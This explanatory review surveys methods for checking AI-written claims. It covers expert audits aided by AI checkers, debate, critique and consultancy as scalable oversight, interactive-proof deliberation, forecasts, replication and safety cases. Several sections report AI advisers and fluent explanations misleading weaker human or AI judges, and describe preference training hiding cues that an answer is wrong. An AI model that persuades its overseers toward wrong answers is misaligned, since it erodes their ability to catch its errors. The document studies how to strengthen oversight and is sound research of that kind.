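The students did much better when they could examine evidence from an AI checker. In each round, the checker gave every claim a verdict and a written justification. If its verdict differed from the current label, the student compared the two justifications and changed the label only if the checker's was stronger. The researchers then scored the checker against the updated labels and repeated the process with a better checker. The students knew that both they and the checkers made mistakes, but they didn't know how good each checker was.

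| Round | AI checker | Accuracy of the labels on hidden claims | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

In the first round, there were 23 hidden claims on which the student started out right and the checker was wrong. The checker misled students into dropping their correct verdict on four of these, or about one in six. Those four were only 2.8% of all the hidden claims, but this error was possible only on the 23. The students also accepted 32 of the 40 challenges in which the checker was right and they were wrong.

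On another 16 claims, the student and the first checker were both wrong. The procedure can't fix an error that the checker shares, because the student reviews a claim only if the checker disagrees. Later checkers must have exposed some of these 16 errors, since only 13 labels were still wrong at the end.

The final 90.9% is a real improvement, but it is only seven points above the score for rejecting everything. Some of the improvement may have come from giving the students more time, because they looked at many claims more than once and no comparison group looked again without AI evidence. Huang and colleagues also had AI checkers audit one another. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the audited checker was alone, so part of the benefit may not require a human.

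Experts spent more than 400 hours on the benchmark's 944 claims, including a separate set on computer science. This averages about 25 minutes per claim. They spent most of that time on the first judgments. In the last two rounds, auditing a claim took less than a third as long as checking one unaided.

### How the automated checkers compare

Huang and colleagues then scored several checkers against the final labels for all 621 claims. All the checkers in this table used GPT-4.1.

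| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | negligible |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |

DeepFact-Eval scored 87.2% with GPT-5. It reads the whole report to understand each claim, searches for documents, and follows up with detailed questions about each one. The first four checkers mostly compare claims with short search results. About 59% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have scored at least as well as any of them. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly all the supported claims, but also roughly 70% of the unsupported ones.

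The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because it helped revise the labels. When it disagreed with a student in the second and third rounds, its argument could lead to a correction. GPT-Researcher and the four cheap checkers had no part in these revisions. They also didn't beat it on the hidden claims, whose answers didn't depend on the audits, so it is probably the best of the group, though its true lead may be smaller than 14 points.

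Expert labels in older datasets may have similar problems. ExpertQA contains AI answers that experts labelled sentence by sentence. The verdicts of DeepFact-Eval, an automated checker, differed from the expert labels on 90 of 200 sentences. Other experts then judged 30 of the disputed sentences without seeing either verdict, and their judgments matched DeepFact-Eval's on 28. However, these experts could use language models, so they may have picked up some of the same mistakes as the checker.

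### When reviewers know the question too well

The two rejected AI research papers mentioned earlier come from a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the AI papers as if for NeurIPS, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

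The reviewers had spent months on the same problems, so few people would know these questions better. But they had also co-authored the study, had already chosen their own approaches, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases and invite other experts to judge the work.

The rejections are still convincing because the criticisms are specific. For example, one agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Other experts can judge that objection without trusting Nguyen's motives. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

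AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults but listed them among numerous minor ones, so the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. This matches the human verdicts, but both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have matched them too. To find out whether the AI reviewer can recognise quality, the researchers would also need to test it on good papers.

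### What makes review better

Reviewers should record a verdict before they see anyone else's. In an early pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a second reviewer from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. If experts also record a verdict before seeing an AI checker's, researchers can count how often the checker misleads them.

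More specific questions probably help too, though the evidence is weaker. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed somewhat more on criteria that called for value judgments, but the wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The clearest benefit of a narrow question may be that anyone with the evidence can confirm the answer.

Reviewers also need to see the evidence, including the context of the original question. The audits in *DeepFact* suggest that evidence from an AI checker can help a great deal, but the students in those audits had to judge it against their own justification. A reviewer who sees only the AI's argument, and has no first verdict to defend, may be easier to mislead than the students were.

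An organisation can test how reliable its reviewers are by planting claims that it knows to be false. If reviewers accept 20 of 100 planted errors, their false acceptance rate on errors of that kind is about 20%, give or take eight percentage points. The organisation should also plant true claims and report separately how often reviewers reject them. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the AI makes, or reviewers may do well on the test and badly on real reports.

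Finally, Huang and colleagues found that checking a difficult claim can take hours and that reviewers' attention fades over a long session, so short batches are probably better than one long sitting. At their average of 25 minutes per claim, one expert would need about 83 hours to check a report with 200 claims. Few organisations will pay for that, so somebody usually has to choose which claims the expert sees.

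## Can critique and debate help a judge who knows less than the author?

Expert review is too slow for most AI-written text, so readers usually have to judge it themselves. They often know less about the subject than the model and can't redo its work. A hospital manager who reads the drug B briefing, for example, can't rerun the trial and may not follow the statistics. The manager could ask the model for an explanation, but a fluent explanation can persuade people even when the claim is wrong. AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which means supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. One of their main proposals is to have a second model argue with the first.

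### Four ways to inform a judge

In this research, the judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether an answer is right. The experiments vary what the judge sees.

In the simplest set-up, the judge sees only the answer. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. Researchers normally assign the adviser an answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. In "open" consultancy, the adviser defends the answer it would have given anyway. In critique, a second model reads the answer and either points out faults or agrees with it. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and the judge picks the winner.

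For the drug B briefing, a consultant would explain why the trial shows that the drug works. A critic might point out that the difference between 14 strokes and 20 could be due to chance. In a debate, the first adviser could answer that objection, perhaps by citing a larger trial, and the second could then criticize that trial.

### Why the truth might have an advantage

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Their central premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, while an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

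Suppose two advisers agree on the starting numbers of a calculation with 1,024 steps but disagree about the result. The judge asks both for the value after step 512. If they agree on it, their disagreement begins in the second half; otherwise, it begins in the first. Each such question halves the range, so after ten questions only one step is in dispute. The judge can settle the disagreement by checking that step instead of all 1,024, without trusting either adviser.

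The premises of this argument often don't hold for prose. It requires one adviser to defend the truth and be able to find the weak point in the lie. But two copies of the same model may share a mistake, so neither mentions it, and a long argument may contain an error that neither can locate. It also requires a judge who is willing to give up an existing opinion and able to settle the point on which the debate ends. The advisers might reduce the drug B dispute to whether the statisticians adjusted properly for age, which the manager can't judge any better than the original claim.

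### Debates judged by people

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with existing opinions about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half held sceptical ones. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, argued for three rounds using reference sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy defended a randomly chosen side.

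*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. To test whether the benefit carried over, another group read a debate but then answered a different question on the same general subject.

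| Subject and set-up | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 448 sessions | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 448 sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Technology, debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Technology, consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Technology, debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |

On COVID-19, debate raised accuracy by about seven points and consultancy slightly lowered it. Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit as smaller for sceptical judges, but debate improved both groups by about seven points. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, which raised the sceptics' accuracy by 5.0 points and lowered the others' by 7.5. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 among sceptics. (The paper's text calls the 4.7 points statistically insignificant,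 while a figure caption calls them significant. With about 220 sessions in each condition, the text is almost certainly right.)

In the technology experiment, the debate group's score rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. This gain looks larger, but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final score has a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%, so these 92 people alone don't show that readers of a debate do better than guessing. The evidence that they improved is stronger, because 19 people switched from wrong to right and only four switched from right to wrong. Random switching would also have produced some improvement, since most people started out wrong, but the expected split would have been about 13.5 to 9.5.

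Another 232 people in the study read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with other people or with language models. Counting everyone gives a steadier estimate. Accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, clearly better than guessing. The discussions made no significant difference.

The test of whether the benefit carries over is inconclusive, because 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing in a group of 89. Carro and colleagues still say the benefit transfers, citing this group's final score, which was nearly the same as the main debate group's. But with groups this small, the true difference could be well over ten points in either direction.

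Both studies suggest that a lone adviser makes people overconfident. In the technology experiment, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy fell slightly. For COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues report that judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

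### When the adviser is usually right

Consultancy does badly in these experiments partly because the researchers make the adviser wrong about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. When the consultant defended the true answer, judges ended up right 84% of the time, and when it defended the false one, 37% of the time. If an adviser is right with probability p, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

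0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

Relying on an adviser passes debate's 70% accuracy once the adviser is right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, judges would reach 79%, or 90% if they believed everything it said. Someone who only wants most answers to be right will struggle to do better than deferring to a good model.

A checker has to catch the cases where the model is wrong. When the consultant was wrong, judges sided with it 63% of the time, while in debates they sided with the false side only 30% of the time. That seems a better argument for debate than the difference in overall accuracy.

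*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested people with advisers that were usually right. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of difficult two-option questions correctly. People who could talk to it got 69%, and those who also saw a short argument for each option got 73%. The short arguments may have helped people a little, but not enough to beat the model alone.

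In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each got 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, which did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. Access to outside evidence may not help much if readers mainly look for confirmation.

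Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who ended up wrong (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answer what they know and accept the model's word on the rest. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and uses a model that is right on 75% of the others would get

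0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%

This does better than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. The advantage disappears when the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers.

### Weaker AI judges and single critiques

Using a weaker model as the judge would make debate much cheaper. Carro and colleagues tried eight models as judges, all since superseded, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the very small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The stronger models already knew most of the facts, so a debate could add little to their knowledge and could still mislead them.

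One result counts against the premise that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. In panels of different models, the lone judge with the wrong answer switched more often.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a weaker AI judge benefits from debate. A model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for it. A second copy of the model acts as critic and may agree or disagree. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct, and a program or answer key establishes whether it actually is. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic. They also reviewed transcripts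 to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
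| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges mainly by making them less likely to accept wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Because both conditions failed together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler one, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

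Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. On the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For code, adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap, so more computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. A developer who wants a verdict on a claim can therefore probably ask for one independent critique and skip the rebuttals.

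Critiques can help human judges too. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented flaws. The PhD students described in the last section also improved when they could weigh an AI checker's evidence against their own.

Elasky and colleagues didn't test open-ended text, and their second condition may be hard to meet there. A judge can trace a program by hand to see whether the critic's counterexample breaks it. The manager can't rerun the drug B trial, but could open the report to confirm an objection such as "the report's safety table shows more serious bleeding on drug B." A critic for a briefing should therefore probably have to say where the evidence for each objection is.

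Earlier experiments also suggest that debate helps mostly by giving the judge information. In reading-comprehension tests where the debaters could quote a story that the judge hadn't read, debate beat consultancy. The gains were smaller or absent when the judge could see everything.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

If information is what helps the judge, a longer or clearer explanation from the same author may add little. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

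Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure whether explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Plain accuracy won't do, because it would reward a reader who believes everything, just as it rewarded the lazy checker in the first section. They instead divide the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without an explanation. They then show raters the explanation and average the share of correct verdicts in the four groups:

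v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

A perfect score is 1. A reader who believes everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing, because they get 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as raters, but first ran a small test with 19 students on competition mathematics. The students judged 127 of 152 answers correctly (83.6%) without an explanation and 123 of 152 (80.9%) with one. A difference of four answers could easily be due to chance, so the explanations probably did no great harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

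Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores for how useful their explanations were, mainly because raters found it harder to catch their wrong answers. Preference training, which teaches a model to write the kind of answer people prefer, can make this worse. Among wrong arithmetic answers that raters accepted when they saw no explanation, raters who read one small model's explanations caught 72% before this training and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removes cues that something is wrong.

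Rewriting the explanations didn't reliably help either. Simpler language lowered scores on the arithmetic problems by up to 0.08. Wording the explanations to sound unsure where the model's confidence was low barely helped, because its confidence often wasn't low when it was wrong.

New information did help. For mathematics, another model compared the explanation with several alternative solutions and marked where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each sub-claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The factual method needs a checker that already knows the answer, so its result is better evidence of what information readers need than of how to provide it.

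### Deliberation as an interactive proof

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ask when a conversation with a model justifies accepting its claim. They borrow from the study of interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. In their version, the verifier is a person who may make mistakes.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser accepts the schedule once the passed checks provide enough evidence, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out first.

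Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs a check correctly. Even if every botched check passes, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

Q = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 1/Q, and a failed check reduces it to zero. A false claim passes a check with probability at most Q, so each check multiplies its evidence by at most Q × 1/Q = 1 on average. Evidence that starts at 1 and never grows on average has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, so an organiser who accepts claims at 20 will accept a false one at most 5% of the time, however cleverly the model answers.

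This guarantee can be expensive. If the list has 100 requirements and only one fails, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it, so q is 0.99. With c at 0.9, Q is 0.991, and the organiser needs

ln 20 / −ln 0.991 ≈ 332

passed checks. That is more work than reading the whole list. An organiser who makes a mistake in one check out of ten would also be likely to reject a good schedule by accident long before the 332nd check. The method works much better when each check is powerful. To verify the product of two large tables of numbers, for instance, there is a random test that catches any error at least half the time, so about five passes are enough.

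Most open text doesn't meet the conditions. The claim must be definitely true or false, which excludes "hospitals should switch to drug B". Each check must also have a known chance of exposing a false claim. The schedule has a complete list of requirements, but nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a causal claim or everything a briefing might have left out. The records must also be correct.

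The requirements on the human judge are just as difficult to meet. The value of c has to hold in every round, whether the reader is tired or fresh, and even if the model words true answers so that they are hard to check, so an average success rate from an experiment isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their protocol on people. The claim must also stay the same throughout the review, but chatbots often revise an answer when a user objects, and each revision would start a new review.

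Some narrow claims about a text come close. For example, the claim "Every quotation in this briefing appears in its source" is either true or false, and the quotations can all be listed. A reader could check a random sample of them, but a program could check them all.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated looser conversations, in which one language model challenged another without prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. This may be because the weaker model challenged only the parts it partly understood. A hospital manager questioning a chatbot about a clinical trial could easily do the same.

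## What can be done when no document settles the claim?

The methods in earlier sections all compare a claim with existing evidence, but sometimes there is none. Nobody can look up whether a newly designed footbridge will hold a crowd, or whether switching to drug B will save £40 million a year. A claim that a discovery is new is also hard to check, because the document that would refute it may be an unpublished draft. People can still test such claims, turn them into forecasts, or set out the arguments for them so that others can look for flaws.

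### Laboratory tests and trials

In November 2026 OpenAI published laboratory results for "minibinders", very small proteins meant to stick to a chosen spot on a target protein. GPT-6.2 designed shapes to fit five human proteins, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. A partner company, Onava, tested 322 of them. Only 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*. The successes covered all five targets, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*.

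So if each design is a claim that "this protein will bind to its target", about nine in ten of the claims were false. This matters less than it sounds, because the test separates the good designs from the bad ones. If every design has a 10.9% chance of binding, independently of the others, 26 designs are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.891²⁶ ≈ 95%

Specialised methods also need only tens of designs for many targets, according to Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*.

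The test can be wrong too. If it reported binding for 1% of the designs that don't bind, about three of the 35 successes would be false, so the 35 are worth testing again. Binding to the target is also only an early step in developing a drug.

Success rates also depend heavily on the task. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that when the models redesigned fragments of five existing antibodies, 179 of 272 (66%) still bound. It also notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a 19% success rate for new binders. The two sets of targets only partly overlap, so this isn't a fair comparison. On a computer-scored benchmark, OpenAI's latest internal model scored 43.7% and RFdiffusion 27.8%, but nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory.

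Laboratory work takes time and money, though automation can reduce both. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with Ginkgo Bioworks, that cut the cost of producing proteins by 40%. A trial that counts strokes in patients is harder to speed up, because researchers have to wait for the strokes to happen.

The existing trial of drug B, with 1,200 patients, was too small to rule out luck. Suppose the true risks of a stroke are the ones it observed, 3.33% on drug A and 2.33% on drug B. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a new trial would need about

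(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0333 × 0.9667 + 0.0233 × 0.9767) / 0.01² ≈ 4,300

patients on each drug, or seven times as many in total. (The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of reaching it.) The same trial could test the claimed saving if the researchers also recorded what each patient's care cost.

### Simulations

A simulation can test a bridge before anyone builds it, but only against the forces the model includes. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways when crowds walked across it. The bridge was strong enough to carry them, but the designers' calculations left out a sideways force. People on a slightly moving deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further sideways. Engineers measured this force by having groups of people walk across the bridge, then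 fitted dampers and reopened it in 2002.

Rerunning the original calculations would have confirmed them. An AI-written assessment that reports a simulation should therefore list what the model includes, so that an engineer can ask what is missing.

### Replication

Replication, which means repeating a study with new data, is a stronger test than rerunning the analysis on the old data. Even rerunning the analysis is often difficult. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that independent teams starting from the raw data could fully reproduce only 28.4% of the articles they examined from one leading psychology journal.

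A project called SCORE attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in the social and behavioural sciences between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of the claims, or 55.1%. The rate was 49.3% when counted by paper. It also depended on how success was judged, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 methods.

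Earlier projects had similar or worse results. One matched the original results of only 39% of 100 psychology papers, and in another, fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments replicated successfully (The New York Times, 2026).

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. SCORE's replications were large enough that the typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the published one. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, because striking results are easier to publish. If the true effect were half as big, the same replication would have only about a 64% chance of detecting it.

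*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) finds that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. Pooling each pair, with a correction for bias in the original, gave evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the method. The pooled estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's.

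A checker that only compares a claim with its source can mark a finding from one of these papers as "supported" even though the finding has only about an even chance of replicating. The odds may be better for newer papers, and are surely better for findings that several teams have already replicated.

### Forecasts

"Drug B will save £40 million a year" can't be scored, because it has no date and no comparison. The saving works out at £1,000 for each of the 40,000 patients who would switch each year. A testable version would be "There is an 80% chance that hospital accounts for the year to March 2029 will show care costing at least £1,000 less per patient in 20 randomly chosen hospitals that switch to drug B than in 20 that don't." The random choice matters because the health service's total spending could fall for many other reasons.

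The Brier score, which the section on debate used to measure overconfidence, is

(p − o)²

for a single forecast. Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails, and lower is better. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If the real chance is 60%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28

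while one who says 60% can expect 0.24.

A track record can reveal much more about a forecaster than a single outcome can. Suppose a model gives each of 25 events an 80% chance, and only 15 happen. If those probabilities were right and the events were independent, 15 or fewer would happen less than 2% of the time, so the model is probably overconfident.

A score also needs a baseline. The Center for Open Science, which helped run SCORE, launched a competition in 2025 for automated methods that predict whether a research claim will replicate, as Tyner describes in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. Replication is well suited to forecasting because each claim gets a fairly clear result within months or years. But on claims like SCORE's, a program that answered "55%" every time, without reading anything, would have a Brier score of 0.247. A method has to score lower than that to show that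 it provides useful information about individual claims.

Many claims take too long to resolve. Nobody can wait 50 years to score a forecast about a flood wall, but an engineer can forecast how far the wall will move in its first winter and how much water will seep under it. If those forecasts come true, we have more reason to trust the model behind the design, though perhaps not its predictions for a flood far bigger than any the wall has faced.

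### Consistency checks

A checker can find some faults in a forecast before the outcome is known. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. The chance that drug B saves money *and* cuts strokes can't be higher than the chance that it saves money. A flood by 2040 must be at least as likely as a flood by 2030.

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that drug B will save at least £40 million and, when asked separately, a 45% chance that it will save less. These add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong. Taking 7.5 points off each gives 62.5% and 37.5%, and this improves the total Brier score whatever happens:

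| | Score for 70% and 45% | Score for 62.5% and 37.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Saves at least £40 million | 0.2925 | 0.28125 |
| Saves less | 0.7925 | 0.78125 |

The check therefore proves that the original forecasts could be better, without anyone knowing the outcome.

Passing the consistency check proves much less than failing it. A model that gives a 99% chance of the saving and a 1% chance of no saving is consistent but may be badly wrong. A model that answers 50% to both questions is also consistent. A developer can make the check useless by asking the model for one probability and subtracting it from 100% to get the other.

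Consistency still seems to be a useful signal when nobody has forced the model to be consistent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found that language models' consistency on logically related questions correlated with the Brier scores their forecasts received once the outcomes were known. Checking consistency can therefore help a developer choose between models before the outcomes are known, but a hospital manager can't use it to tell whether a particular forecast is right.

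### Safety cases

An engineer can't crash a new aircraft a thousand times to measure how often it catches fire. In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is a tree, with the main claim at the top, arguments that break it into smaller claims, and evidence at the ends of the branches. For a footbridge, part of the tree might be:

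- Claim: the bridge is safe for a crowd of 500.
  - Argument: it is safe if it can withstand each way in which it could fail.
    - Claim: the steel can carry the weight. Evidence: load calculations and the supplier's certificate.
    - Claim: the bridge won't sway dangerously. Evidence: a simulation. Doubt: the simulation leaves out how walkers react to movement. Status: open.
    - Claim: inspectors will find rust in time. Evidence: the maintenance plan.

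Engineers call a recorded reason for doubt a defeater. It stays open until somebody answers it with evidence or changes the design. Without the written doubt, a reader would see only that a simulation supports the claim. The tree also shows the argument in the second line, which doesn't hold if the list of possible failures is incomplete.

A safety case can look thorough and be wrong. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed the aircraft's safety case for a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

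The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. It found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire risk from the duct, and had not made this clear when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ signed the work off without properly checking it, and the project team accepted it. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the people involved were documenting a conclusion they already believed.

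A very simple program could have caught part of this by not marking the safety case complete while any hazard was open or unclassified. But it would have missed any hazard that somebody had closed for a bad reason or that nobody had listed.

### Can language models find the gaps?

Finding a missing doubt requires knowledge of the world, so a language model might help. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues had language models suggest defeaters, or reasons for doubt, for the safety arguments of two systems. The models found some known defeaters and some plausible new ones. Missing a valid doubt could kill somebody, and an engineer can quickly dismiss a silly one, so this is a good use for a model even if many of its suggestions are wrong.

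Letting a model decide whether an argument passes is riskier. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested this on argument graphs, which are diagrams whose links show which statements support or undermine others. They took the correct graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts and made 404 faulty versions, each with one defect. Some versions lacked a required field, used the same label twice, or had a link to a statement that didn't exist. In others, a claim supported itself through a circle of links.

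Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every graph three times. Depending on the kind of defect, it caught between 93% and 100% of them in all three runs. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.2% of the correct graphs when given the same input. An ordinary program caught every defect and raised no false alarms, taking about a thousandth of a second per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for Gemini. The program was bound to pass this test, because the researchers planted only defects that break its rules.

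False alarms were more common on graphs that contained exceptions (13.8%, against 5.6% for the others). The model sometimes treated a statement that blocks an argument as one that supports it. That would be a serious weakness in a safety case, where every recorded doubt is a statement that blocks an argument.

The program also misses some errors. The researchers let the model fill in the type of each argument as free text and didn't give the program a list of permitted types. When the same model generated new graphs, 24 of the 112 contained an invalid type, and the program couldn't detect these errors until somebody wrote the list.

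Bąba and Chudziak propose starting with the exact checks that need little computation, then running a logic solver, and using language models only for questions that neither can decide. Debate between models would come next, and human judgement last. The order is sensible, but they haven't yet built the solver stage or tested the whole sequence. Their graphs also had only three to ten statements, while a real safety case can have hundreds. None of the planted defects resembled the most important one in a safety case, a well-formed argument that leaves out a hazard.

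### Rating how certain the evidence is

Medicine has a different way to record doubt. GRADE, a system that many guideline writers use, rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- The studies have flaws that could bias the results.
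- The studies disagree with one another.
- The patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- The estimate is imprecise.
- Studies with unwelcome results may be missing from the literature.

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large.

The evidence that drug B cuts strokes comes from a randomised trial, so its certainty rating starts at high. But the trial recorded only 34 strokes, which makes the estimate very imprecise, so a reviewer might well lower the rating by two levels, to low. GRADE's guidance on wording reserves "may" for low certainty and "probably" for moderate, so the briefing should read "drug B may cut strokes". A program could enforce that rule by comparing the wording of each claim with the rating beside it.

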